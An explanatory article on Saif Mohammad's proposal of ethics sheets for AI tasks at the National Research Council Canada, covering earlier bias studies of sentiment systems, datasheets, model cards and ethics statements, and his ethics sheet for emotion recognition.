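# Saif Mohammad's ethics sheets for AI tasks and responsible language research at the National Research Council Canada

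## Bias studies and ethics documents before the proposal, 2018 to 2021

An ethics sheet is a survey-style document that sets out the ethical questions in automating a task, such as recognising emotions in text, before anyone builds a system for it. Saif M. Mohammad, a computer scientist at the National Research Council Canada (NRC), proposed the form in 2021. He works in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software to analyse or produce human language. By then, he and his NRC colleagues had spent some years measuring and cataloguing what goes wrong when software judges people's language. Other researchers had meanwhile designed documents in which the makers of a dataset, model or paper disclose its limits.

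The NRC is a Canadian federal research body whose mandate is set by the National Research Council Act, according to its *About the NRC*. It was founded in 1916 and is based in Ottawa. The World Economic Forum's *National Research Council of Canada* lists aerospace, clean energy, life sciences, metrology and digital technologies among its fields. Mohammad's online CV (2024) lists him as a Senior Research Scientist there from October 2014 and a Principal Research Scientist since January 2024. He mainly studies emotion in language.

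### Sentiment analysis and emotion lexicons

Sentiment analysis is the automatic detection of attitudes in text, such as labeling the hotel review "the room was filthy" as negative. In *Sentiment Analysis*, an overview of the field, Mohammad (2020) also uses the term for inferring joy, anger or fear. The overview includes examples of why this is hard. "Another Monday, and another week working my tail off" conveys frustration without an overtly negative word. Someone who mentions that a war has created a refugee crisis may be sad about it or may be reading the news.

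Many systems use an emotion lexicon, a list of words with the emotions that people associate with them. For example, *delighted* is listed with joy, *death* with sadness and *furniture* with no emotion. Mohammad built one of the best-known examples, the NRC Emotion Lexicon, with Peter Turney. They asked large numbers of online workers about each word, and *Crowdsourcing a Word-Emotion Association Lexicon* (2013) reports entries for more than 10,000 pairs of a word and one of its senses. The workers' agreement on whether a word was positive or negative was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity.

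### The 2018 study of gender and race bias

In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (2018), Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad, both at the NRC, tested whether sentiment analysis systems score people differently by gender or race. Earlier work had mostly looked at one or two systems. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had access to far more because Mohammad was an organiser of a 2018 competition in which teams built programs to rate the emotion in tweets. The programs had to give each tweet a number between 0 and 1 for the intensity of anger, fear, joy or sadness, or for valence, meaning how positive the writer's state of mind was.

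Their method rests on pairs of sentences that differ in a single word:

- "My daughter feels devastated"
- "My son feels devastated"

Kiritchenko and Mohammad built the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of 8,640 sentences, from eleven templates. Seven had a slot for an emotion word, and four were neutral, such as "I saw \<person\> in the market". They filled the person slot with ten pairs of noun phrases, such as *my mother* and *my father*, and with forty first names, half of them common among African Americans and half among European Americans. The sentences in a noun-phrase pair differ only in the gendered word, so if a program rates one higher, that word must be the cause, and nobody needs to know the correct score for either sentence. For first names, they compared averages over whole groups of names so that the associations of any one name would not decide the outcome.

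Competitors received these sentences as a second test set "of unknown origin" and learned its purpose only afterwards, so they could not tune their programs to pass. Fifty teams made 219 submissions. Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested each one statistically for whether its scores differed consistently between groups. They used a strict significance threshold because they ran 438 tests in all.

| Task | Submissions | No consistent gender gap | Higher for women | Higher for men | No consistent race gap | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names |
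|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 12 | 21 | 13 | 11 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 46 | 11 | 12 | 23 | 5 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 45 | 12 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 46 | 12 | 18 | 16 | 6 | 35 | 5 |
| Valence | 36 | 5 | 22 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Across the five tasks, 76% of submissions showed gender bias and 85% showed racial bias. Most submissions gave sentences with African American names higher scores for anger, fear and sadness, and gave the same sentences with European American names higher scores for joy. Kiritchenko and Mohammad noted that this pattern matches common stereotypes.

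The gaps were small. Among submissions with a consistent gap, the average difference was at most 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1, although the largest single difference was 0.34. Whether a steady gap of 3% harms anyone depends on the use, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad left that open. The headline share is easy to misread because the test measured whether differences were consistent, not how large they were. On anger, the twelve submissions with no consistent gender gap had larger average differences (about 0.04) than those with one (under 0.02), but their errors went in both directions. Most of the submissions without a consistent gap had also done badly on the ordinary tweets, so much of the "unbiased" group looks noisy rather than fair.

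The study could not establish where the bias came from. A simple baseline program that learned only from the competition's labelled tweets also showed small gaps, which suggests that the tweets contributed. But many teams had added other resources, often including the NRC's own lexicons, and the organisers lacked the detail to separate their effects. *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg*, a 2020 review of sentiment research, called the corpus a good step but limited to gender and race. The corpus covers only two genders and two racial groups. The percentages describe programs from 2018, many of them support vector machines or small recurrent neural networks, and do not apply to the language models that have since replaced them.

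### The limits of emotion lexicons

*Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment Lexicons* (Mohammad, 2020) lists eleven things, several of them technical, that users of lexicons like Mohammad's own should know. A lexicon usually records the emotion of a word's dominant sense, but a specialised field may use the word in a different sense. Its scores only rank words against each other, so the midpoint of the scale does not divide positive words from negative ones. The NRC lexicons are available in over 100 languages through automatic translation, which produced more errors in some languages than in others.

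Other items concern whose perceptions a lexicon holds. Mohammad had asked workers how speakers of English perceive a word, which is a question about perceived emotion and has no expert answer. The usual way to combine their replies is by majority vote, which makes the most frequent reply the entry. When social groups perceive a word differently, this keeps the view of the group with the most annotators, and readers may take that view for the correct one. Mohammad advised users to warn explicitly against that reading, and he released the individual replies where he could. He did not treat every reply as valid, since annotators make mistakes and some hold prejudices. Some entries give low valence to the names of demographic groups. These may be useful to a historian of prejudice, but Mohammad told other users to take care not to amplify them, and to delete entries if necessary.

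The most useful of the practical tips at the end of the paper is that analysts who count words can report that "the use of anger words grew by 20%", but not that anger itself grew. The paper also advises against inferring the emotion of a single sentence from its words.

The advice is sensible, but it leaves most of the work to the user, and Mohammad did not estimate how many entries carry an inappropriate bias. The document looks like an early version of the ethics sheets. It lists short considerations under headings, gives advice for each, and presents them as a starting point open to additions. Mohammad cited it in his *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (2021).

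### Abusive language and human rights

Other NRC researchers took a similar approach to abusive language detection. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020) surveyed the large literature on software that detects hate speech, threats and insults. Earlier surveys had dealt mainly with techniques, but this one grouped the field's problems under eight ethical principles, including privacy, accountability, non-discrimination and human control. The researchers took these principles from a Harvard review of AI principles and linked them, where possible, to human rights such as freedom of expression.

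Their central finding is that tools meant to protect vulnerable people can silence them. Leading toxicity detectors were 1.5 times more likely to mark posts by Black writers as offensive, and Black activists reported that Facebook deleted posts about their own experiences of racism. Detectors were also easy to evade. In 2018, adding a word like *love* to an offensive post was enough to get it past Perspective API, a widely used detector.

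Kiritchenko and colleagues traced part of the problem to the definition of the task. Researchers disagreed on what hate speech is, so the same message could count as hate speech in one dataset but not in another. One re-examination cast doubt on 10–15% of the human labels in two popular datasets, and models that did well on one dataset often did poorly on another. The survey's remedies therefore range from task formulation to deployment. Some replace deletion, for example by nudging users to reconsider a post or by answering abuse with counter-speech. The survey reviews the literature on the ethics of one task, and in that respect it is closer to an ethics sheet than anything Mohammad had published by 2020.

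### Datasheets, data statements, model cards and ethics statements

While the NRC group studied particular tasks, researchers elsewhere were trying to make disclosure routine. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics. In a datasheet, a dataset's makers state why they built it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what others should and should not use it for. If the data concern people, the makers also state whether those people knew about the collection and consented to it. Gebru and colleagues wanted makers to read all the datasheet's questions before collecting anything and to answer them at each stage, while they could still change their plans. They opposed automating the process for the same reason.

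Data statements serve a similar purpose for language data. Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, asked a dataset's makers to report the language variety, the situation in which people spoke or wrote, and the age, gender, ethnicity and native language of the speakers and annotators. They write a long version, ideally at about the time they create the data. Anyone who trains or tests a system on the data adds a summary of 60 to 100 words to their own paper.

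A model card is a one- or two-page document that a model's makers publish when they release it. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) said the card should list intended uses, out-of-scope uses and disaggregated results, which show performance for each group of people separately instead of one average. They also wanted results for combinations of groups, and illustrated why with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The court saw that the company hired women and Black people, but missed that the women were white and the Black workers were men.

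Datasheets and model cards both remained in use. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) treats datasheets as an existing standard to build on, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyses about 32,000 model cards.

An ethics statement is a section of a research paper in which the authors discuss its ethical issues, usually written as they prepare the paper for submission. NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, made a statement of broader impact compulsory in 2020 and replaced it with a checklist a year later. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed all 1,898 statements from 2020. The statements averaged 169 words, about 10% of papers effectively opted out, and authors wrote more about benefits than harms. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3.

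The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society in NLP, encouraged ethics sections without requiring them. ACL 2021's *Ethics FAQ* offered authors extra space and advised them to include a section when in doubt. Benotti and Blackburn (2022), in *Ethics consideration sections in natural language processing papers*, found that only 90 of the conference's 572 long papers (15.7%) had one. Of those 90 sections, 74% described benefits and 52% described possible harms. A fifth addressed neither, and mostly declared that there was no risk or that the workers had received fair pay. Sections that had gone through the conference's ethics review discussed harms more often than those that had not (69% against 43%). Reviewers could demand changes, so the difference may be due to compliance as much as to authors' own reflection.

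Mohammad's *Recent News and Publications* lists a talk on the purpose of research ethics statements and a panel on responsible publishing at a 2020 NLP conference, where Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who led the data statement and model card proposals, also spoke. His reservation about all these documents was that each covers a single piece of work.

### The controversies behind the proposal

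*Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks* (Mohammad, 2021) opens with cases in which technology had harmed already disadvantaged people. One is Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 finding that commercial programs for classifying gender from faces were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong up to a third of the time on darker-skinned women. Others are gender bias in machine translation and the mass testing of emotion recognition on vulnerable groups. For the last, Mohammad cites a report by the human rights organisation Article 19 on the Chinese market for the technology and a 2021 BBC story by Jane Wakefield about its testing on Uyghurs.

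He also cites Delphi, a system that returned moral judgments on situations users typed in. Delphi appeared in October 2021, so Mohammad added the example in revision, some months after his first draft in July. Its makers had trained it on online workers' judgments of short descriptions, many of them from the discussion site Reddit. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) examined Delphi and found faults in the data. For instance, Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", which is medical advice rather than an ethical judgment.

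Talat and colleagues' main objection went further and applied to any attempt to automate moral judgment, with Delphi as the example. Delphi's makers described it as a model of what people believe, but Talat and colleagues argued that a machine's answers to moral questions amount to guidance on what users ought to do, and that nobody can hold the machine to account for them. They also argued that an average of opinions is a poor substitute for the argument through which people revise their moral views. Better data or a more accurate model would not resolve this objection, and a datasheet or model card for Delphi would have had no obvious place to raise it.

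## The proposal: one ethics document for each task

Mohammad wanted each AI task to have its own document for objections of this kind. He uses *AI task* to mean anything people may want to automate with AI, and *AI system* to mean one particular model that does it. Google Translate, for example, is a system for the task of translation.

### From draft to publication

Mohammad posted the first draft of the proposal in July 2021. In its abstract he promised an example ethics sheet for emotion recognition, but the example soon became too long for the paper. He put a version on his blog and asked for comments, then made it a separate article, which he posted in September 2021 and submitted to the journal *Computational Linguistics*. The proposal appeared in May 2022 as a 12-page paper at the ACL conference in Dublin. In its final abstract, Mohammad offered a template of 50 considerations instead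 of the full example, with emotion recognition as the running illustration. The journal published the 40-page *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* in June 2022.

The questions and answers at the end of the paper changed too. In one draft, Mohammad proposed that conferences create a track for non-computational ethics work, so that people who write sheets would get credit for them. The nine questions in the ACL version leave out this proposal but include a new question about whether sheets slow research down.

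### The argument

Mohammad called datasheets and model cards "pivotal inventions" but listed several limits, including a conflict of interest. The people who write these documents want reviewers to accept their paper and others to adopt their work, so they have strong reasons to describe it favourably. Gebru and colleagues do ask makers to say who funded a dataset, and Mitchell and colleagues want a model card to name the developer, partly so that readers can infer possible conflicts. These disclosures warn readers, but they don't remove the conflict, because the same people still write the document.

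Mohammad also argued that authors tend to write boilerplate. He gave no figures, but later evidence supports him. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,580 ethics statements from NLP papers published in 2022 and 2023. Most of the 2023 statements consisted of disclaimers, typically that the work raised no ethical concerns, that annotators were paid fairly or that the authors followed the ACL's code of ethics. Over a third of the papers identified no ethical issue. The study classified the statements without judging whether they were true, so some of the disclaimers may be accurate.

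Mohammad also wanted the analysis done early enough for a team to decide against building a model. A model card accompanies a finished model, which its makers are unlikely to abandon. He called both datasheets and model cards "post-production" documents, which is a little unfair to datasheets, because dataset makers should read the questions before they collect any data. In the slides for his conference talk, he made the narrower point that they "are not meant to be public before the work begins", which is true of both. Other teams therefore cannot learn from them in time.

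The last step is that some questions belong to the task and not to any system. Mohammad's example is software that detects personality traits from what a person has said or written. Before anyone chooses a dataset or a model, he wrote, they should ask:

- What would automating this do to society?
- How could people use or misuse it?
- Is there enough credible science behind it to justify trying?
- Which theory of personality should the software rely on, and what follows from that choice?

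In a 2021 talk, Mohammad added a question about privacy. Suppose a company wants to screen job applicants by inferring their personality from their writing. It could learn from a datasheet whose writing the training data contain, and from a model card how accuracy varies between groups. But if people's words are a poor guide to their personality, the company should not screen applicants with this product or any rival. A conscientious developer could raise the problem in the model card's section on ethical considerations. But each developer would then have to work through the same psychology literature, and those with a product to sell would have the least reason to do it well. Mohammad used the example only to raise the questions and did not answer them.

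Mohammad also argues that a few careful sheets could serve the tens of thousands of new researchers then entering the field, as survey articles do. Many of these researchers were under pressure to publish within months, and the relevant discussions were scattered across many conferences and journals.

Some of the four complaints support the proposal more than others. Independent audits of each system would address the conflict of interest and much of the boilerplate, and an ethics review at the start of each project would address the timing. Neither would require a document about the task as a whole. The case for ethics sheets in particular is that all systems for a task share some questions, and answering these once saves work. The personality example is persuasive on both points.

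### What an ethics sheet contains

Mohammad describes an ethics sheet as a "semi-standardized article". Its writers bring out assumptions in how people usually frame the task, explain the trade-offs in each choice and list common ways to reduce harm. They may call some uses inappropriate, but mostly they help readers judge what suits their own situation. A sheet has four main parts:

- **Preface:** why and how the authors wrote the sheet, their relevant professional or lived experience, the difficulties they met, and a version number, date and contact address.
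- **Introduction and scope:** what the task is, the forms it takes, the key terms and what the sheet leaves out. A sheet might cover speech but not text, for instance.
- **Motivations and benefits:** why people want to automate the task.
- **Ethical considerations:** the main part, with the trade-offs, the ways to reduce harm and the literature.

The intended readers include researchers, engineers, teachers, policymakers, people whose data the systems use and the public. Because one text is unlikely to suit them all, Mohammad recommended at least two versions. One would explain, without jargon, how the technology may affect people and how they can challenge it. The other would discuss the choices developers face. He wrote only the developers' version for emotion recognition and hoped to add one for other readers after more feedback.

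The template sorts its 50 considerations into five groups. Four follow the stages of building a system: task design, data, method, and impact and evaluation. The fifth, on privacy and social groups, applies to all four stages. Mohammad made the template from the emotion sheet, largely by rewording headings. "Emotion Model and Choice of Emotions" became "Theoretical Models and their Implications", and "Embracing Neurodiversity" became "Embracing Diversity".

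To adapt it, a writer puts the facts of the new task under each heading. In a sheet on personality detection, the heading on theoretical models would cover the competing theories of personality, and the one on aggregate and individual prediction would cover the difference between describing a population and judging one applicant. Items on crowdsourcing, websites' terms of service and models' energy use would carry over to most language tasks with little change.

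Other parts still reflect the template's origin in work on emotions. The version Mohammad presented at the conference still included "Norms of Emotions Expression", which a writer on machine translation would have to replace. The template also has no separate headings for false statements or copyright, both pressing issues in text generation, though Mohammad allowed for extra sections where a task needs them.

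| Document | Author | Timing | Object | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | The dataset's makers | They read the questions before collecting data and answer them as they go | One dataset | To make the makers reflect and help others decide whether to use the data |
| Model card | The model's makers | On release | One trained model | To state intended uses and performance for different groups |
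| Ethics sheet | Anyone, often researchers who work on the task | Before the next system, with later revisions | One AI task | To help people decide whether and how to automate |

Ideally, an ethics sheet is written before any system is built, but this is possible only for new tasks. Mohammad thinks people who propose a new task should publish a sheet along with the paper that introduces it. For existing tasks, he advises writing one now, as he did for emotion recognition, which already had many commercial and government users.

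In the conference talk, Mohammad compared ethics sheets to the safety data sheets that the law requires for hazardous materials. The comparison shows their purpose well, but no law requires anyone to write or read an ethics sheet.

### Objections and replies

The ACL paper is a position paper. Mohammad credits ethics sheets with fourteen benefits, including better datasheets and more thought about whether to automate, but he did not test whether a sheet changes anyone's decisions. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of developers the same brief and only one group an ethics sheet. Without such evidence, Mohammad's replies to objections are arguments at best, and some are only assertions.

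**Who has the authority to write one?** Mohammad says nobody does, and he argues this reply most fully. Under the heading "No One Sheet to Rule them All", he compares sheets to survey articles, which readers value without treating them as the voice of a whole field. Small teams may miss important perspectives. Large community efforts are hard to manage and tend to keep only uncontroversial ideas that do not threaten those in power. He therefore wanted different groups to write several sheets for each task, and warned against a single authoritative one. In the emotion sheet, he says that he does not speak for researchers on emotion recognition, and he invites dissent.

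This answers the worry about authority but is less convenient for readers. A newcomer with a few months to publish, who wanted one place to look, may now find three sheets that disagree. Mohammad lists progress "towards consensus and standards" as a benefit, but he does not explain how a reader should choose between rival sheets. He included "How should we use ethics sheets?" as a discussion question on his conference slides, but it is not among the nine questions he answers in the paper.

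Mohammad says anyone may lead the work on a sheet, but it should include the voices of everyone with a stake, especially the people whom the technology affects, although the work can start on a smaller scale. For the emotion sheet he consulted scholars in several disciplines and took comments on the blog post, but that may not be enough. Karamolegkou and colleagues also asked 200 people about their concerns over language technology. Professionals mostly named issues that already appeared in the papers' ethics statements, while other respondents raised many new ones, such as isolation, over-dependence and the loss of human creativity. The survey went out through social media and mailing lists, so it doesn't measure public opinion, but it suggests that experts writing alone will leave things out.

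A task can be as broad as emotion recognition or as narrow as detecting sentiment in book reviews. Mohammad says that community interest can decide how broad a sheet should be, as it does for survey articles, and that overlapping sheets are useful, but he gives little argument for this. Overlap doesn't harm coverage, but a sheet's breadth affects how much guidance it can give. The emotion sheet covers nine kinds of inference, from what a writer feels to what a reader feels, and Mohammad notes that each may suit some contexts and not others. Task boundaries are even harder to draw for a general-purpose language model, which performs many tasks.

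Mohammad argues more firmly that even low-risk tasks need sheets, because every task affects people somehow and nobody can know that the risk is small without looking. If it is small, the sheet can be short, and others can still challenge it. One of his examples of harm is a search result that named Kannada as the ugliest Indian language, for which Google apologised. He lists it under information extraction, a task that few people would have thought sensitive.

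Mohammad concedes that researchers cannot foresee every harm. But he argues that they have done too little to anticipate any, that recent work on AI ethics has put them in a better position to do so, and that they can revise a sheet as they learn. This is a good reply for established tasks, where the writer can compile harms that have already happened, but a weaker one for new tasks, which have no such record. The people proposing a new task would also write its first sheet, and they have the most to gain from the task's success.

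Mohammad gives two answers to the objection that ethics sheets will slow research down. The first is that sheets help people who want to build responsibly do so faster. The second is that where speed comes at other people's expense, "slowing down is good". The first answer is plausible, since a sheet saves its readers a literature search, but he offers no evidence of time saved, and a sheet won't save time for a developer who would have skipped the search. The second is a value judgement that many readers will share, but it concedes the objection.

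Asked why academics should care about deployment, Mohammad replied that commercial developers build on academic research. He added that academics are often free of conflicts of interest because they do not risk their jobs by raising concerns. The first point is sound, but the second is only an assertion, and it is hard to reconcile with his opening complaint that authors describe their work favourably to get it published and adopted. Researchers who write about a task they have spent their careers on have a similar interest in its reputation.

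A study that Mohammad later co-authored also gives reason not to assume that academics are independent of industry. *The Elephant in the Room* (Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues, 2023) examined the CVs and web pages of 681 authors from ACL 2022, the conference where he presented the proposal. Of the faculty members with information online, 66% had received industry funding. The share was 72% in the United States, 69% in China and 38% in Europe. Among students, 74% had held an industry scholarship or internship. The study counted financial ties and did not examine whether they affected what anyone wrote, but the ties are common enough that independence should be checked for each author.

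Mohammad's better answer is the rule that no sheet is authoritative, which lets a critic with no stake in the task publish a rival. The preface also helps, because a sheet's authors state their relevant experience there. The template has no question about who funds their work, but one would be easy to add, and datasheets already include one about who funded the dataset.

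## The ethics sheet for emotion recognition

Mohammad's first full ethics sheet, the *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, has 50 considerations in five groups and an appendix of 57 recommendations. It deals mainly with written text, though Mohammad says several of its points also apply to faces, voices and other signals.

| Group | Considerations | Typical questions |
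|---|---|---|
| Task design | 10 | Which emotion does the system infer, on what theory, and who benefits? |
| Data | 13 | Whose writing and whose labels does the system learn from? |
| Method | 8 | Whom does the method leave out, and how much personal information does it need? |
| Impact and evaluation | 10 | For whom does the system fail, and how can people challenge it? |
| Privacy and social groups | 9 | Did people agree to the inference, and how does it affect groups? |

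The considerations range in length from two or three sentences to a page, and some recommendations are more specific than others. Mohammad tells dataset makers to limit how many posts they take from any one person, because a small share of users write most tweets, and he cites a study of loneliness that kept at most three tweets per user. A reviewer could check whether a dataset follows this advice. The recommendation to "consider whether the chosen metrics are measuring what matters" gives a developer much less to act on. Mohammad warns that following all the recommendations would not guarantee an ethical system.

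The main sheet is labelled "version 1.0". Mohammad wrote that dissent and discussion could lead to revised or new sheets, but the sheet's journal record lists only the original publication of June 2022. The sheet predates ChatGPT, and its discussion of language models stops at systems like BERT, which developers adapted to a task using a small set of labelled sentences.

### Felt, conveyed and perceived emotion

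Suppose a friend cancels dinner and Sara replies, "Fine, whatever." She may feel hurt, want to convey that she doesn't care, and strike her friend Li as angry. Mohammad asks developers to decide which of these a system should infer, because the data they need depends on the answer.

Researchers who collect tweets with hashtags such as #angry learn what the writers chose to convey. Most NLP projects instead pay other people to label the tweets, and those labels record what readers perceive. A system that matches the labels 90% of the time can predict readers' impressions, but its score is not evidence that it can identify what the writers felt. Asking the writers would help, though Mohammad holds that people cannot fully determine even their own emotional state.

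Mohammad therefore recommends that no one claim a system can determine a person's emotional state from their words, face or gait. At best, he says, a system captures what someone is trying to convey or what others perceive, and often inaccurately. Because this recommendation is about claims, a company could follow it by changing "detects anger" to "detects perceived anger" in its brochure. Mohammad also asks developers to explain the difference to everyone concerned, but the new wording protects people only if the company's customers act on it.

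Many systems take the simpler approach of measuring how emotional the words are, regardless of whose emotions they describe. This works reasonably well for phone reviews, where angry words probably express the customer's opinion, but badly for reviews of novels, because a reader who loved a tragedy will still use words of grief to describe it.

Despite these concerns, Mohammad thinks machines can usefully infer some small part of people's emotions. He compares these systems to translation software, which often produces a helpful result without understanding either language.

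### Theories of emotion, faces and words

Basic Emotions Theory holds that a few emotions, such as joy, sadness and fear, are more basic than the rest, and that people everywhere show them with similar facial expressions. The psychologist Paul Ekman made it influential from the 1960s. Mohammad says the theory appeals to developers because human labels are hard to obtain in large numbers, and the theory lets them work with a short list of emotions. It also offers developers of face-reading systems a fixed link between an expression and a feeling.

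Mohammad first writes that many of the theory's tenets "stand discredited or are in question", and later that they "stand debunked". The first wording is safer, since a tenet in question may still turn out to be true. He relies mainly on the work of the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, including a 2019 review with colleagues that found that facial expressions are an unreliable guide to emotion.

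He sets out three alternatives:

- **Dimensional theory** places feelings on scales, chiefly valence (pleasant or unpleasant), arousal (active or sluggish) and dominance (in control or not).
- **Appraisal theory** explains an emotion by how a person evaluates an event, so two people can react differently to the same news.
- **Constructed emotion**, Barrett's own theory, holds that the brain builds emotions from experience and from signals in the body.

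If the body helps to construct emotion, then illnesses such as Parkinson's disease and depression will change people's emotional lives, and a system that learned from healthy people may misread those who are ill. Mohammad still accepts categories like joy and guilt, because people talk about their feelings in these terms. He asks developers not to call any emotion "basic" unless they accept the theory of basic emotions.

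Mohammad also finds little credible evidence that a face reveals an inner state, but points to a substantial literature on how language reflects the mind. He adds that no evidence shows language can reveal even a substantial part of someone's emotional state. The comparison is somewhat generous to his own field. For faces, he relies on a review of whether inner states can be inferred from them. For language, he cites general works by Noam Chomsky, George Lakoff and Steven Pinker, along with studies of emotional wording, none of which test whether software can infer one person's feelings from one post.

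### How majority voting removes a reading

Mohammad had objected to the use of majority voting in word lists, and the emotion sheet extends that objection to whole sentences. In an invented example, six of ten annotators label "They gave my shift to someone else again" as anger and four label it as sadness. A majority vote would record only anger and discard the other four labels.

Now suppose a thousand sentences split the same way. The annotators have cast 6,000 votes for anger and 4,000 for sadness, but the dataset labels all 1,000 sentences "anger". A system trained on it won't learn to answer "sadness". If the developers made the test set the same way, a system that always answers "anger" will score 100%, even though four in ten annotators chose "sadness".

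The damage is greater if the four share a dialect or culture, because the dataset then leaves out their group's interpretation every time. Mohammad adds that users may learn from such a system which ways of expressing emotion count as normal. He compares this to animated films, whose stock expressions can spread one culture's habits around the world.

Developers could keep the whole distribution, 60% anger and 40% sadness, or publish separate labels for each group of annotators. Some researchers want to abandon majority voting and train systems on every reply. Mohammad is more cautious because, as with word lists, not every reply is valid. A single annotator who labels the sentence as joy may have noticed sarcasm or clicked the wrong button, and the vote count doesn't show which. He advises researchers to release the individual replies, admit what the vote may have missed, try statistical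 methods that allow several labels, and check for prejudice by hand. He does not say how many votes a minority label needs before developers should keep it.

### Neurodiversity and the problem of assigning groups

Mohammad criticises emotion research for assuming that all users are alike. Autistic people and people with alexithymia (difficulty identifying and describing emotions) may express feelings in ways that are rare in a system's training data. He wants developers at least to acknowledge this limitation and report results separately for different groups. He also recommends giving affected people a say in the design, and quotes the disability movement's slogan "nothing about us without us".

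Disaggregating results requires knowing who belongs to which group, and this brings two of Mohammad's aims into conflict. Asking people is the most respectful way to find out, but some will decline to answer, and researchers may later merge the answers they do get into categories that people didn't choose. Guessing gender or race from names or writing style avoids having to ask, but it misgenders some people and treats social categories as fixed traits. A tool that guesses these categories could also help someone persecute the people it identifies.

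Mohammad's best suggestion is to measure something closer to the suspected cause of the error. A team testing face recognition can compare skin tones instead of races, and one testing language software can compare grammatical gender in the text instead of the writers' social gender. This won't always work, because nobody can find out whether a system fails autistic writers without knowing which writers are autistic. In such cases, a small study with volunteers who give informed consent seems better than guessing the diagnoses of thousands of strangers.

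### Manipulation, group privacy and appeals

A chatbot needs some sense of a user's mood to avoid saying something hurtful. A company could use the same ability to detect when a customer is sad and therefore, according to Mohammad, likely to buy more. He considers influence more acceptable when, for example, it helps people stop smoking. He asks developers to decide how much influence and what kind of consent suit the context, which leaves the decision to the party that profits from the influence.

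He also wants artificial agents to disclose at the start of a conversation that they are not human. Later writing about companion chatbots suggests that disclosure is not enough. In *Feeling Machines*, Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues (2025) point out that people who know they are talking to a machine can still become deeply attached to it. They call for certification and legal limits as well as disclosure.

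Privacy rules usually protect individuals. Mohammad borrows from the philosopher Luciano Floridi the idea that groups need privacy too. Floridi wrote, "There are very few Moby-Dicks. Most of us are sardines." A fishing net is meant to catch the shoal, not a particular sardine. Similarly, an advertiser may want to know only that young renters in a certain district are anxious this month. The advertiser can exploit their anxiety without knowing their names, so removing names from the data does not protect them.

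Mohammad follows scholars who consider contestability, the means to challenge a system's predictions, more valuable than explanations. He suggests tools that let people change the input and see how the output changes, or find the most similar case that received a different result. These would help a developer or a journalist find faults. Someone wronged by a system also needs a person with the authority to reverse the decision, and the emotion sheet gives little guidance on who that should be.

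### An insurer and a health agency

Mohammad's examples of inappropriate uses include raising someone's insurance premium because software has inferred a mental health condition from their social media posts. He gives the case one sentence, but it can be analyzed more fully using his considerations.

Suppose a life insurer scores two years of each applicant's public posts for signs of depression. The posts show what applicants chose to convey to their followers, so a depressed applicant who posts jokes may get a good score, and a healthy applicant who writes about a friend's death may get a bad one. The software has little information about any one applicant, so it relies on patterns in other people's writing. It may misread dialects that were rare in its training data, and it may penalise someone who has since recovered. Applicants wrote the posts for other purposes, and they cannot contest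 the score unless the insurer tells them about it.

Mohammad objects to this use whether the inference is made "accurately or inaccurately", so better data, disclosure and an appeals process would not fully answer him. Even a perfectly accurate score would make people pay more for being ill, and might discourage them from writing about their distress. The insurer could reply that it already asks applicants about their medical history, a serious point that Mohammad does not address. But applicants can see a questionnaire, correct it and decide whether to answer. If the insurer gave them the same control over the score, the remaining objection would be to pricing by health at all, which is more a question about insurance than about emotion recognition.

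The insurer may also have bought software designed for product reviews. *An Ethical Framework for Guiding the Development of Affectively-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (Ong, 2021) separates the duties of developers from those of operators, the organisations that use a system. Mohammad's appendix mostly addresses both together, which makes it harder to tell who should have stopped the insurer.

A health agency might count sad words in hundreds of thousands of posts each week to see whether public mood falls during a pandemic, without making decisions about any one person. Many random misreadings cancel out in a large average, and a constant bias has little effect on the trend because it is the same every week. For these reasons, Mohammad generally considers inferences about large groups more reliable and less dangerous than inferences about individuals. He still advises treating the result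 as one source of evidence among many and involving public health experts.

With the agency's method, the average may change if older people leave the platform, even though nobody's mood has changed. A government could also use the same counts to find districts where anger at its policies is growing. Aggregation reduces the harm from errors about individuals, but it doesn't protect a group from someone who wants to target it.

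### Whether to build such systems at all

Mohammad opens the emotion sheet by asking whether anyone should build emotion recognition systems. He declines to answer because, he says, the question is underspecified: the term covers both studies of how people express gratitude and software that looks for dangerous passengers at airports. This is a good reason not to give a single verdict, but one could still judge particular uses separately.

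Mohammad calls the airport software and the insurer's scoring inappropriate, along with detecting people's political stance to persecute dissidents. He tells readers not to use emotion recognition for fully automated decisions. He also writes that existing systems should not be deployed where their decisions could harm people's lives, which, read literally, would rule out many commercial uses on individuals. But he argues that machines need some ability to recognise emotions to interact with people respectfully. His position is therefore closer to supporting emotion recognition with exceptions than to neutrality.

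Stark and Hoey (2021), in *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, are more suspicious of the field than Mohammad is, and argue against taking computer scientists at their word about what these systems measure. They classify the theories of emotion that AI systems rely on and the data, such as facial expressions, used as proxies for emotion, then examine what follows from each combination. Like Mohammad, they consider the choice of theory an ethical one. But Mohammad mainly advises the people who make that choice, while Stark and Hoey, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, want the subject to play a larger part in political and ethical debate.

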